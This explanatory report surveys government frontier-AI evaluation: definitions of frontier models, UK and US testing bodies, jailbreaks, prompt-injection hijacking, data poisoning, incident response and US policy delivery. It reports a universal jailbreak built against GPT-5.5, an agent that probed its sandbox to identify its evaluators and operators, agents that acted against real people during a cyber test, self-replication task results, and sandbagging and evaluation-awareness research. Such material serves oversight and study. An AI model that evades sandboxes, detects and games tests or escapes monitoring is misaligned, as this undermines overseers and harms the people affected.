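# How governments evaluate frontier AI: robustness testing, incident response and national evaluation centres

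## What are frontier AI evaluation, adversarial robustness and AI incident response?

Frontier AI evaluation tests the most capable general-purpose AI models to find out what they can do and how well their safeguards work. Developers test their own models, and since November 2023 governments have also set up bodies to do this testing, which lets them check developers' claims. Adversarial robustness is how well a model or system keeps behaving as intended when someone tries to make it fail. AI incident response is containing and recovering from an event in which an AI system is attacked or causes harm.

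Two government bodies have done much of the early work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. CAISSI began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, before taking its current name.

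### What counts as a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Laws need a more precise definition so that developers can check whether their own models qualify. Lawmakers have defined frontier models in two ways, by the amount of computation used to train them and by what they can do in tests.

| Text | Term | Where the line lies | Who can move it |
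|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | General-purpose AI model with systemic risk | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | European Commission |
| California SB 53 | Frontier model | More than 10²⁶ training operations | State legislature, on yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Covered frontier model | Score on a classified test of cyber abilities | Director of the National Security Agency |

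Computation is useful as a threshold because a developer can estimate it before training starts. California's statute requires officials who review the definition to consider whether developers can tell early if the law covers them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). But computation only correlates with ability. In October 2024 the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* described using it as a proxy to choose models for testing, and acknowledged that this could miss other systems that pose a risk. Better training techniques also produce more capable models from the same computation, so any fixed threshold becomes outdated. The EU allows for this by making its 10²⁵ figure only a presumption and letting the Commission designate models below it that have equivalent capabilities or impact (AI Act Service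 Desk, *Article 51*, consolidated text current to 27 July 2026).

The United States took the second route in June 2026. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to build a classified benchmark of cyber abilities and has the Director of the National Security Agency set the threshold. A small, efficiently trained model can still meet such a threshold. But someone has to test a model to find out whether it does, and the public cannot see the benchmark. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, pointed out that the order leaves open which factors will count and how much the government will disclose about them. The benchmark also covers only cyber abilities, so it would miss a model that is dangerously capable in biology but weak at hacking.

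A model that took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train is presumed to be a systemic-risk model in the EU but does not count as a frontier model in California. Its status with the US federal government depends on its hacking ability.

### Testing capabilities and testing safeguards

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, such as finding software vulnerabilities. A safeguard evaluation measures how well the protections around the model stop people from getting harmful help from it. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from February 2025, uses the term "misuse safeguards" for the technical measures developers take to prevent such help. Some apply to people who already have access to the system, and others keep dangerous users from getting access.

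AISI tested both the capabilities and the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in spring 2026. In tests on simulated computer networks, the model completed one multi-step attack from start to finish, only the second model to do so according to the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*. It failed at another simulation that ended in an industrial control system. AISI researchers also attacked the safeguards meant for public use. They needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, an input that defeated the safeguards on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. The two results matter more together because a model that can break into networks poses limited danger to the public while its safeguards hold, and a jailbreak gains an attacker little if the model has no dangerous skills.

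Capability testers often ask for a version of the model with its safeguards removed, because a model that refuses to write attack code will fail a hacking test however skilled it is. Anyone who later gets past the refusals could still use that skill. AISI therefore asks developers for a "helpful only" version, which has not been trained to refuse, alongside the version meant for release. It also wants to be able to switch safeguards on and off and to train the model further for particular tasks.

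Even with such access, a capability score is closer to a lower bound on a model's abilities than an upper bound. Better prompts, extra software tools or more training may draw out abilities that the testers missed. The AI Security Institute acknowledged in 2024 that it had a long way to go before it could claim to match what a well-motivated attacker could draw out. Testing therefore gives good evidence of the abilities a model shows, but weaker evidence that it lacks others.

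### Adversarial robustness and the main attacks

The standard vocabulary for attacks comes from NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy with co-authors from both the American and the British institute. The taxonomy treats robustness as a system's ability to withstand attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning. It does not cover ordinary inaccuracy, such as a chatbot inventing a court case when nobody has attacked it.

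Four kinds of attack matter most for what follows:

- A jailbreak is an input with which the user of a model gets around the restrictions on its outputs, so that it does what its safeguards should refuse.
- Agent hijacking, which the taxonomy places under "indirect prompt injection", means planting instructions in an email, web page or file that an AI agent will read, so that the agent acts for the attacker instead of its user.
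- Data poisoning is tampering with the material from which a model learns, for instance by buying up web domains that a training dataset points to and replacing their content.
- Model theft is taking a model, or the details of how it works, without permission; the nearest term in the taxonomy is "model extraction", which means working out those details by sending the model queries.

Jailbreaks and hijackings are easy to confuse, since both exploit text that a model reads. In a jailbreak the user is the attacker and any victim is someone else, while in a hijacking the user is the victim. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* gives the examples of a hijacked agent that sends out its user's sensitive data or downloads and runs malicious code. Banning abusive customers may help against jailbreaks, but it doesn't protect a customer whose agent opens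 an email containing malicious instructions.

Many of these weaknesses stem from a design problem. Vassilev and colleagues explain that a language model receives its instructions and the data it works on through the same channel, so an attacker who controls some of the data can insert instructions. Database software has had a similar flaw for decades.

### What counts as an AI incident

An AI incident, broadly defined, is an event in which an AI system comes under attack, or in which its use or failure causes harm. On 14 May 2026, NIST held a workshop on managing such incidents as part of its work on America's AI Action Plan, the federal AI strategy. In *AI Incident Management*, presented at the workshop, Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed dividing the field into two parts.

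They named the first category "AI under attack". It covers cases in which someone without lawful authority jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, or of the systems and information connected with it. Examples would include poisoned training data, a stolen model and a compromised cloud server that runs the model. In the second category, "misuse or malfunction", the AI system is the source of the harm. Misuse includes a criminal getting a model's help with a bioweapon, or a state running hacking operations through several accounts with an AI company. Malfunction covers invented facts, chatbots that encourage a user's delusions, and failures in critical infrastructure. Raunak and Cihon suggested that this second category might be limited to harms to national security and public safety.

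The split follows existing guidance. Security teams already have procedures for attacks on computer systems, and NIST, whose guidance on the subject dates back to 1991, plans to update them for AI. It plans separate recommendations for misuse and malfunction. Some incidents can fall into both categories, such as a jailbreak that yields help with a weapon, which is both an attack on the model and a misuse of it. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, raised another difficulty at the same workshop, which is that AI may be present only on the attacker's side. The company whose systems are breached then has an ordinary cyber incident, with none of its own AI systems affected, while the developer of the attacker's model has a case of misuse.

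The relative size of the two categories is uncertain. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) cites an analysis of 169 publicly reported incidents between 1988 and 2021, of which 95% involved no attacker. The sample ends before chatbots and agents came into wide use and includes only incidents that reached the media, so the proportion today could be quite different. The analysis still suggests that a response system built purely on cybersecurity would have missed most of the earlier cases.

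Legal definitions are narrower than NIST's. Under California's SB 53, the theft of a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) is a "critical safety incident" only if it leads to death, bodily injury or a catastrophe as the statute defines it. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also count, even if nobody is hurt, provided that the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

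### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, distinguishes three activities in its May 2026 issue brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. Information sharing is the continuing exchange of safety-relevant knowledge among developers, researchers and governments, usually before anything has gone wrong. Incident reporting is a formal notification to a designated authority that a qualifying incident has occurred, though people often use the term loosely for everything that happens once a problem comes to light. Incident response means containing the incident, limiting the harm and recovering, often under severe time pressure.

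A developer that discovers a new jailbreak technique and warns its competitors is sharing information. If a criminal later uses the technique to cause harm above a legal threshold, the developer must report the incident to the authority. Closing the criminal's accounts and repairing the safeguard are incident response, which the developer must do without waiting to file the report.

The Forum draws two warnings from the distinction. The first is that companies will share less if a voluntary disclosure can trigger a legal duty to report. This is plausible, but the Forum is an association of the companies that would have to report, and the same brief argues for narrow definitions of what they must report. The second warning, which is harder to discount, is that requiring reports does not give a government the staff or procedures to act on them.

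### Evaluators, standards bodies and regulators

An evaluator, such as AISI, tests models and describes the results. techUK (2024), a trade association, noted early on that AISI did not intend its evaluations to label systems "safe" or "unsafe", and AISI itself later called the science too young for certification. A standards body writes definitions and recommended methods that others may adopt. NIST's attack taxonomy is an example, and its guidance is voluntary. A regulator has legal powers to compel the companies it supervises. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has such powers over providers of general-purpose models.

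The American centre is both an evaluator and a standards body. CIO Dive, a trade publication, described it as testing models for weaknesses while working with industry on voluntary security standards. Executive Order 14409 did not make it a regulator, since the section on frontier models expressly rules out any mandatory licensing or permission for their release. If a developer declines to cooperate, a regulator can open proceedings, but an evaluator that depends on agreements has no unreleased model to test, and a standards body can only hope that customers will ask for its standard.

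### From Bletchley to the first institutes

The present arrangements date from the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, joined the EU in a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute (AISI) at the summit, and the United States announced its own institute the same week. AISI describes itself as the first state-backed organisation dedicated to making advanced AI safe, secure and beneficial. Its first test areas were misuse, societal impacts, autonomous systems and safeguards, which it took from a government paper published before the summit. By February 2024 it had taken on 23 researchers and begun testing models before their developers released them, which is known as pre-deployment testing.

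Other governments followed within months. Japan opened an institute in February 2024, and the same month AISI agreed to work with Inria, a French public research institute. On 2 April the British and American institutes agreed to test models jointly. At the AI Seoul Summit in May, 27 countries and the EU recognised that governments have a significant role in setting risk thresholds, the points beyond which a model's risks would be unacceptable without countermeasures. In November the British and American institutes published their first joint test of a model before its release, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and in December they published one of OpenAI's o1. Both institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025.

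## What do national AI strategies promise?

A national AI strategy sets out what a government intends to do about AI and which of its agencies should do it. It is usually not a law, so companies do not have to follow it. America's AI Action Plan, which the White House released on 23 July 2025, is a useful example because it covers evaluation, robustness and incidents, and because outside researchers have checked how much of it the government delivered. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an annotated copy of the full text, classes the plan as applying mainly to government rather than the private sector.

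The plan has three parts, on innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security, and all three cover some aspect of testing or incidents. The innovation part includes robustness research and general work on evaluation. There, the White House argued that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence or wherever lives are at stake. The infrastructure part covers incident response, after power grids and data centres. Tests of frontier models for national-security risks come near the end, under diplomacy and security. The White House argued that American models are the most capable, so their risks preview what foreign adversaries will soon have.

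None of these passages includes a budget or a completion date. Their only timetable is that CAISSI (then CAISI) should hold meetings on evaluation methods at least twice a year. Four months after the plan's release, CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, called it an ambitious foundation, but also a "high-level blueprint" with open questions about implementation and legal authority.

### How much the government delivered in a year

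The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) audits what the administration had done by 27 August 2026. The auditors counted 103 recommendations. The administration had completed a public output for seven, had partly carried out 54 and was still working on nine. The auditors could not verify the other 33 from public sources.

Those 33 are hard to interpret. Some of the work may be secret, which is likely where the White House gave a task to the intelligence agencies, and some may never have started. The total is also less exact than it looks. NIST counts "over 90" actions, and one recommendation, on building national-security evaluations, appears word for word in the passages on both frontier models and biosecurity.

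The test for success was also modest. Most of the evidence the auditors found consists of guidance, requests for information, task forces and announcements. They acknowledged that the record is strongest where a department can satisfy a recommendation by issuing a document, and weaker where it needs money from Congress or lasting coordination between agencies. This favours evaluation, because much of it ends in a published guideline or report. A document can help agencies prepare for an incident, but handling one requires several of them to work together at short notice.

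### Evaluation for agencies and regulators

The White House plan, under the heading "Build an AI Evaluations Ecosystem", asked NIST for guidelines to help federal agencies run their own tests, for their missions and for compliance with existing law. By March 2026 NIST had released a draft, AI 800-2, and was taking comments. It covers automated benchmark evaluations, in which software gives a model a fixed set of tasks and scores the answers. NIST wrote it for technical staff at any organisation that evaluates AI, a wider audience than the plan required, but the draft covers a narrower subject. NIST accepted that benchmarks cannot meet every purpose and expected to write voluntary guidelines for other types of test.

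More direct help for agencies should come from the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the federal government's purchasing. In March 2026 GSA announced a partnership with NIST to produce evaluation guidelines and checklists for other agencies. It already ran USAi, a platform launched in August 2025 where agencies can try AI models without building their own systems. GovCIO Media's *One Year Later* lists USAi among the plan's most significant results. It is less clear whether agencies learn much from using such tools. The Wilson Center cites a finding by Congress's auditors that four agencies, including GSA, were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases.

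The White House wanted CAISI to bring federal agencies and researchers together twice a year to compare ways of building evaluations. NIST interpreted this promise loosely. In a briefing to its advisory committee on 27 March 2026, NIST (2026) listed a public webinar series against this item, though its Information Technology Laboratory runs the series rather than CAISI. The March session drew more than 1,700 registrations, but its topic was international AI standards. The April session, on building measurement into systems of AI agents, was closer to what the White House had asked for.

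Two other evaluation promises concern shared facilities. The Energy Department and the National Science Foundation (NSF) were to invest in testbeds where researchers can try AI systems in secure, realistic settings, and the NSF has funded some for agriculture, transport, disaster response and wireless networks. NIST was also to convene its AI Consortium, which has more than 290 member organisations, to develop new measurement methods. In March, NIST still listed a "re-envisioned" consortium as future work.

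The White House also suggested that regulators explore, over time, using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI. This could have been the most consequential idea in the passage, because regulators, unlike NIST, can penalise companies. But the plan names no regulator and lists no action for carrying out the suggestion.

### Testing frontier models for national security

The White House strategy put CAISSI in charge of evaluating frontier models for national-security risks, together with agencies that have expertise in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. CAISSI was also to lead assessments of adversaries' AI systems, looking for security flaws, foreign influence and backdoors (hidden behaviours that someone can trigger later). The White House separately recommended that CAISSI study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking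 points. The centre's current mandate from NIST contains nearly the same tasks, but replaces "AI" with "SI", for super intelligence.

The White House wanted American models tested "in partnership with" their developers. Its plan gives CAISI no power to demand a model, so testing depends on developers' cooperation.

The United States has delivered more on its promise to evaluate models than on robustness or incidents. The Wilson Center lists published evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3's cyber abilities that CAISI carried out with the UK's AISI. The auditors took this as evidence of a working evaluation programme, since a single report could have been a one-off. However, all three models are Chinese. NIST's agreements with American developers provide for sharing results confidentially, so the public can see much less of the work on the models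 that the White House considered most capable. This makes it harder to check whether the government is keeping its promise to test American models.

The auditors also found no public record of how agencies use the findings when they buy AI or protect critical infrastructure. They were inclined to excuse this because the AI industry itself is confused about how relevant benchmarks are. It is still a serious gap, because the government has shown that it can test models and publish the results but not that the results change any decision.

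The White House also told agencies to recruit leading AI researchers but did not say how many. According to ExecutiveGov, NIST said in December 2025 that it was looking for experts through federal hiring, guest research posts and work with nonprofits so that CAISI could deliver seventeen tasks under the plan.

Whitford and Dress (2026), in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan*, judged in July that the White House's approach to security vulnerabilities had "veered" from the 2025 plan, causing uncertainty in the market. In June, for instance, Executive Order 14409 gave the Director of the National Security Agency a role that does not appear in the plan.

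### Research on robustness

The main promise on robustness was a research programme under the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the military. DARPA was to work with CAISI and the NSF on interpretability (making a model's behaviour and decisions understandable to people), control (keeping a system within limits that its operators can verify) and adversarial robustness.

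DARPA and the NSF announced the programme, AI Forge, on 1 June 2026, a little over ten months after the plan. They had prepared it at a January workshop with eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies, according to the workshop report (DARPA, 2026). The report sets 15 research challenges for university-led teams. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) justifies public funding by arguing that many of the problems most important for national security have no immediate commercial use, so companies neglect them. The argument is stronger for studying how a military system should behave when an enemy adapts to it during a battle than for stopping strangers from hijacking AI agents, which companies that sell agents already have good commercial reasons to do.

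The AI Forge programme's funding rules are a better guide to what it can achieve than the response to its call for universities to describe their skills. DARPA's *AI Forge* presents the nearly 130 responses as proof of urgent national demand, but responding took little effort. GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, on the programme's contractor-run website, explains the rules. Each university may submit one proposal per cycle, on one challenge. A council chooses which teams present at a "Pitch Day" and then which of them receive a 12-month award. In the first cycle, a project could cost at most $1.5 million, including salaries and overheads, with computing costs counted separately. Winners are expected to release their results under permissive open-source licences, so that companies and agencies can use them freely.

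In August 2026 the same website listed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published outcomes. Because awards last 12 months, no project could finish before the second half of 2027. This is a normal pace for university research, but slow for a field in which attacks change along with the models. DARPA planned to revise the challenges every six months to allow for this. By November 2026 the second cycle had nine research questions and a fourth area, AI assurance, which is about justifying continued trust in a system as conditions change. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists two questions on robustness, one of which is how to keep AI secure and available through a compromise. That question overlaps with incident response because it assumes that some attacks will succeed.

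The second promise on robustness was a hackathon at which American academics would test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, control and security flaws. The White House listed the Defense Department, the Energy Department, CAISI, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the NSF and academic partners as organisers, but did not name a leader. Neither the Wilson Center's written account nor GovCIO Media's round-up mentions the hackathon. It would have been much cheaper and quicker to organise than AI Forge, so lack of money is an unlikely explanation for its absence.

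Elsewhere in the plan, the White House treats robustness as a quality that government systems should have. The Director of National Intelligence was to publish a standard on AI assurance for the intelligence agencies, and the Defense Department was to keep refining its own guidance. For critical infrastructure, the White House wrote that all safety-critical uses of AI should involve robust systems that can detect changes in performance and warn of attacks such as data poisoning. None of the recommendations that follow would require the owner of a power station or a hospital to buy such a system. The White House also asked for new security standards for data centres, which are relevant to preventing model theft. By August 2026, NIST had published an initial draft on threats to AI data centres, with recommendations that the Wilson Center describes as basic.

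### Preparing for AI incidents

The White House made three recommendations on incident response, aimed at limiting the effects on critical services and infrastructure if AI systems fail.

Under the plan, NIST, including CAISI, was to work with the AI and cybersecurity industries so that incident response teams have standards, procedures and equipment suited to AI. The plan's example of equipment is "fly-away kits", portable sets of tools that a team takes to the site of an incident. The plan does not list the contents, but a kit for AI might need software to examine a model's records or check whether someone has altered its weights.

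The next recommendation was to revise the playbooks of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that helps protect civilian government networks. The playbooks set out steps for handling cyber incidents and vulnerabilities. The new versions should require an agency's chief information security officer to consult its chief AI officer, its privacy officials and CAISI where appropriate. Other agencies should then update their own procedures to match.

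The last recommendation was for the Defense Department, DHS and the Director of National Intelligence to encourage the responsible sharing of information about AI vulnerabilities, in coordination with four White House offices and councils. A related recommendation, in the passage on critical infrastructure, was to set up an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) under DHS, where companies in vital sectors could exchange warnings about threats to AI security. DHS was also to write guidance to help private companies fix AI-specific vulnerabilities.

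These measures extend existing cybersecurity practice to AI, an approach better suited to attacks on AI systems than to misuse or malfunction. If a chatbot encourages its users' delusions, a chief information security officer may have no reason to consult the playbook. The plan does not define an AI incident in a way that would settle whether the playbook covers such a case, and it does not require developers to report incidents.

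Progress has been slow. NIST's March 2026 briefing listed the items of the plan it was working on, and incident response was not among them, although NIST did hold its workshop on the subject in May. In February, the AI-ISAC was still a matter of "ongoing policy dialogue" with no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported in November that the White House had left CISA out of its new AI task force, even though the 2025 plan depends on CISA's playbooks. On 12 November, almost 16 months after the government promised to prepare for AI incidents, the task force was still discussing progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

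### Which promises have an owner

The table lists the main American promises, the agency the White House put in charge of each, and the public record of delivery. Other governments may have divided the same work differently.

| Subject | Promise | Lead agency in the plan | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Guidelines for agencies' own tests | NIST, including CAISSI | Draft on automated benchmarks; GSA partnership |
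| Evaluation | Meetings at least twice a year | CAISSI | NIST counts a public webinar series |
| Evaluation | National-security tests of frontier models | CAISSI | Several published evaluations, those cited by the Wilson Center all of Chinese models |
| Robustness | Research programme | DARPA | AI Forge announced June 2026; no active projects in August |
| Robustness | Testing hackathon | None among the organisers | Absent from the Wilson Center and GovCIO Media accounts |
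| Incidents | Standards, procedures and kits for response teams | NIST, including CAISSI | Workshop in May 2026 |
| Incidents | Revised playbooks | None named; the playbooks are CISA's | Absent from the Wilson Center and GovCIO Media accounts |
| Incidents | AI-ISAC | DHS | Under discussion in February 2026 |

Naming a lead agency seems to have helped, but it was not enough. The hackathon and the playbooks, the two promises with no lead agency, have the least public documentation. But the White House named DHS to lead the AI-ISAC, and more than six months later a CISA official could not say when it would be ready. The task itself probably mattered as much. CAISI could test a downloadable Chinese model and publish a report largely on its own authority, while DHS needed companies and other departments to agree on what they would share, with whom and under what legal protection.

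Responsibility for handling AI incidents is the least clearly assigned. CAISI or its parent, NIST, leads most of the work on evaluation, and DARPA leads the main programme on robustness. Preparation for incidents is divided among NIST, CISA, the rest of DHS, the Defense Department and the Director of National Intelligence, but the White House put none of them in charge of the response. An agency facing an AI incident would have to fall back on the arrangements for ordinary cyber incidents.

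## How does the UK AI Security Institute test frontier models?

AISI tests models with their developers' consent and has no legal power to demand access to a model or block a release. It shares its findings with the developers, who can then strengthen their safeguards before release, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*.

### Mandate and place in government

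AISI was a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) until 2026. In July of that year, the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, began to distribute DSIT's functions among other departments. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* moved responsibility for AISI to the Cabinet Office. Two days later, its *AI to power change at the heart of government* put AISI specifically in a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which also houses an AI Taskforce. In October, AISI's website still listed DSIT as its department. The move brought AISI closer to the Prime Minister but gave it no new powers over companies.

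The voluntary arrangement may change. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended voluntary testing but declined to rule out a law. In October, Taylor (2026) asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether AISI was still fit for purpose, and said it was on a "delicate path" as calls for regulation grew louder. AISI relies on companies' goodwill for access, so it has reason to be careful about how it joins those calls.

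Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the institute's current name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. In a letter to the chair of the Commons technology committee, Kyle (2025) said "security" better reflected a focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. His same-day written statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), also linked the institute to the government's growth plans, which depended on Britain mitigating AI's risks. In *Our 2025 year in review*, Beaumont (2025), AISI's director later that year, described the resulting remit as clearer and more focused. It remained fairly broad, however, and the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 still had sections on political persuasion and emotional dependence on chatbots.

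### Money, staff and agreements

The government gave AISI £240 million in the 2025 Spending Review, out of £2 billion for its AI Opportunities Action Plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The autumn 2026 Budget added £120 million, according to *Budget Bytes* (2026) by techUK, which had lobbied for an increase.

Annual press figures are rougher. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the American centre's allocation at about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of AISI's budget. That implies AISI gets about $80 million (£60 million) a year, which would match the Spending Review sum if the government spread it over four years.

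The AI Security Institute's official staff numbers date from May 2024, when it reported a technical team of more than 30 researchers. The team has almost certainly grown since then. Two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, now lead the institute.

AISI gets access to models through voluntary agreements. By the end of 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere had each signed a broader memorandum with the British government that included a commitment to work with AISI. Google DeepMind had a research partnership covering shared data and joint publications, and Microsoft followed in May 2026 with an agreement on testing high-risk capabilities and safeguards. In June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was among a handful of organisations given access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

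Such access can also stop. In September AISI disclosed that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. By 12 October AISI was testing the latest generation again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quotes Narayan as saying that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

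### How one evaluation runs

AISI's cyber tests of Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, are a good example of the procedure because AISI published both the design and the results.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) first chooses a model to test. It said in 2024 that it had concentrated in its first year on systems likely to match or surpass the best existing ones in general ability. The developer then connects AISI's software to the model, often before release. As a trusted testing partner, AISI can have the model's safety filters disabled, but it often cannot train the model further. This is one reason it warns that its scores may be too low.

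AISI tests a checkpoint, a saved version of a model that the developer may still be improving. Anthropic later gave AISI a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which did considerably better. Pre-release test results therefore do not always apply to the model that customers use.

AISI next decides which risks to examine, mainly in cyber, chemistry and biology, autonomy, loss of control, safeguards, and effects on society. It does not use every method in every area. As a state body, AISI can build national-security information into these tests, which a private evaluator usually cannot do.

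The simplest tests run automatically. In a "capture the flag" task, the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, which software can then check. The full suite has 96 tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to the AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The easiest tasks suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest require a security expert with at least ten years' experience. AISI gave Mythos Preview about five attempts at each task because a model can succeed once and fail the next time.

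Each of these tasks tests one skill, but a real intruder has to combine many. AISI therefore also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out a whole attack. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, so the range does not test whether it can break in.

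For its long biology tests, AISI asks models to write laboratory protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment, and other language models score them from 1 to 10. A score below five means an essential component is missing. AISI had some of the protocols tried in a laboratory to check that the scores were meaningful. It also runs "uplift" studies, which compare novices who have a model with novices who have only the internet.

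AISI interprets models' scores by comparing them with human results. People with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38% on its biology questions and 48% on its chemistry questions. AISI timed experts on over a third of its cyber tasks and relied on experts' estimates of how long the rest would take, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The estimates are weaker evidence, and AISI acknowledges they may be too high or too low.

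AISI shares its findings with the developer. In a March 2026 parliamentary answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Narayan said that AISI measures capabilities and recommends ways to reduce risk. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* also lists national-security partners and other governments as recipients of the findings.

AISI withholds the details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, and its Trends Report does not label individual models or companies. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* does name the model and gives its scores. It includes advice for organisations defending their networks but no recommendations to Anthropic, so readers cannot tell from it whether the tests led the company to change anything.

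### Inspect

AISI built testing software called Inspect and made it open-source in April 2024. Inspect handles tasks common to most evaluations, such as writing prompts, giving a model tools, running long exchanges and having one model grade another's answers. In November 2024 AISI added dozens of ready-made evaluations. Later tools help testers isolate AI agents from other systems, build cyber tests and search the long records that agents produce.

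According to Beaumont, governments, companies and academics around the world use these tools, and Inspect and its companions are the most widely used government-backed evaluation tools. In June 2026 AISI also released an Engineering Playbook, which describes its whole testing platform in five layers. AISI suggests that other organisations could follow it to build "their own AISI". Shared software makes it easier for one institute to rerun another's test. It helps outsiders less in checking AISI's most sensitive results, because they can't download the secret tasks.

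An agent under test runs inside a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it from everything else, but this isolation is difficult to achieve. In April 2026 AISI described an experiment that put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. This is a problem for measurement as well as security, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. AISI has tightened its evaluation security since July, when agents in one of its cyber tests acted against real people and organisations.

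### The baseline of December 2025

The Trends Report combined two years of tests on more than 30 models released up to October 2025. AI has advanced since then, but the report is still AISI's broadest published set of measurements and the best baseline for judging later results.

The best models of late 2023 completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks, which require one to three years of experience. Two years later the figure was 50%. In 2025 AISI tested the first model that could complete at least one expert-level task. Models also improved at software tasks of an hour or more, from almost never finishing them in late 2023 to succeeding over 40% of the time by mid-2025.

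AISI reports its biology and chemistry results relative to its human experts' scores, which makes them easy to misread. The biologists averaged 38%, and the best models scored up to 60% higher than that, or about 61% of the marks. On questions about why an experiment had gone wrong, the models scored almost 90% higher than experts. They were weaker at tasks with many steps. They could find the genetic sequences needed for a plasmid, a ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, but struggled to design one from start to finish.

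Uplift results are more important for judging risk than tests of what a model knows, because they measure how much it helps novices. Non-experts using a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people using the internet alone. This does not mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. The confidence interval ran from 2.8 to 7.9, so the effect was clear but its size was uncertain. Writing a protocol is also easier than carrying it out. AISI mentions internal studies in which novices with a model succeeded at hard laboratory tasks. Those who consulted it more did better, though this may be because keener or more careful novices asked more questions.

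AISI also tested skills that a model would need to escape human control. One set of 11 tasks covered parts of self-replication, such as passing a bank's identity checks, buying computing power and copying itself onto new machines. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were better at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, than at copying themselves onto new machines and staying there. The tasks were simplified versions of the real steps, and AISI judged that models were unlikely to complete the whole sequence in real conditions.

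A model could make all such scores misleading by deliberately underperforming, which is known as sandbagging. AISI confirmed that models can do this when told to. It then searched more than 2,700 records of its past tests and found no model reasoning about underperforming on purpose, although a few detected the evaluation and acted differently. The search relied on what models wrote as they worked, so it could have missed a model that underperformed on purpose without writing about it.

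In its research on AI's effects on society, AISI found that larger models were more persuasive in political conversations, and that training a model specifically to persuade had an even greater effect. The same techniques tended to make models less accurate. But AISI also found that people who researched political issues with a chatbot and people who searched the internet became better informed to almost the same degree. In a separate survey of 2,028 people in the UK, a third had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so daily.

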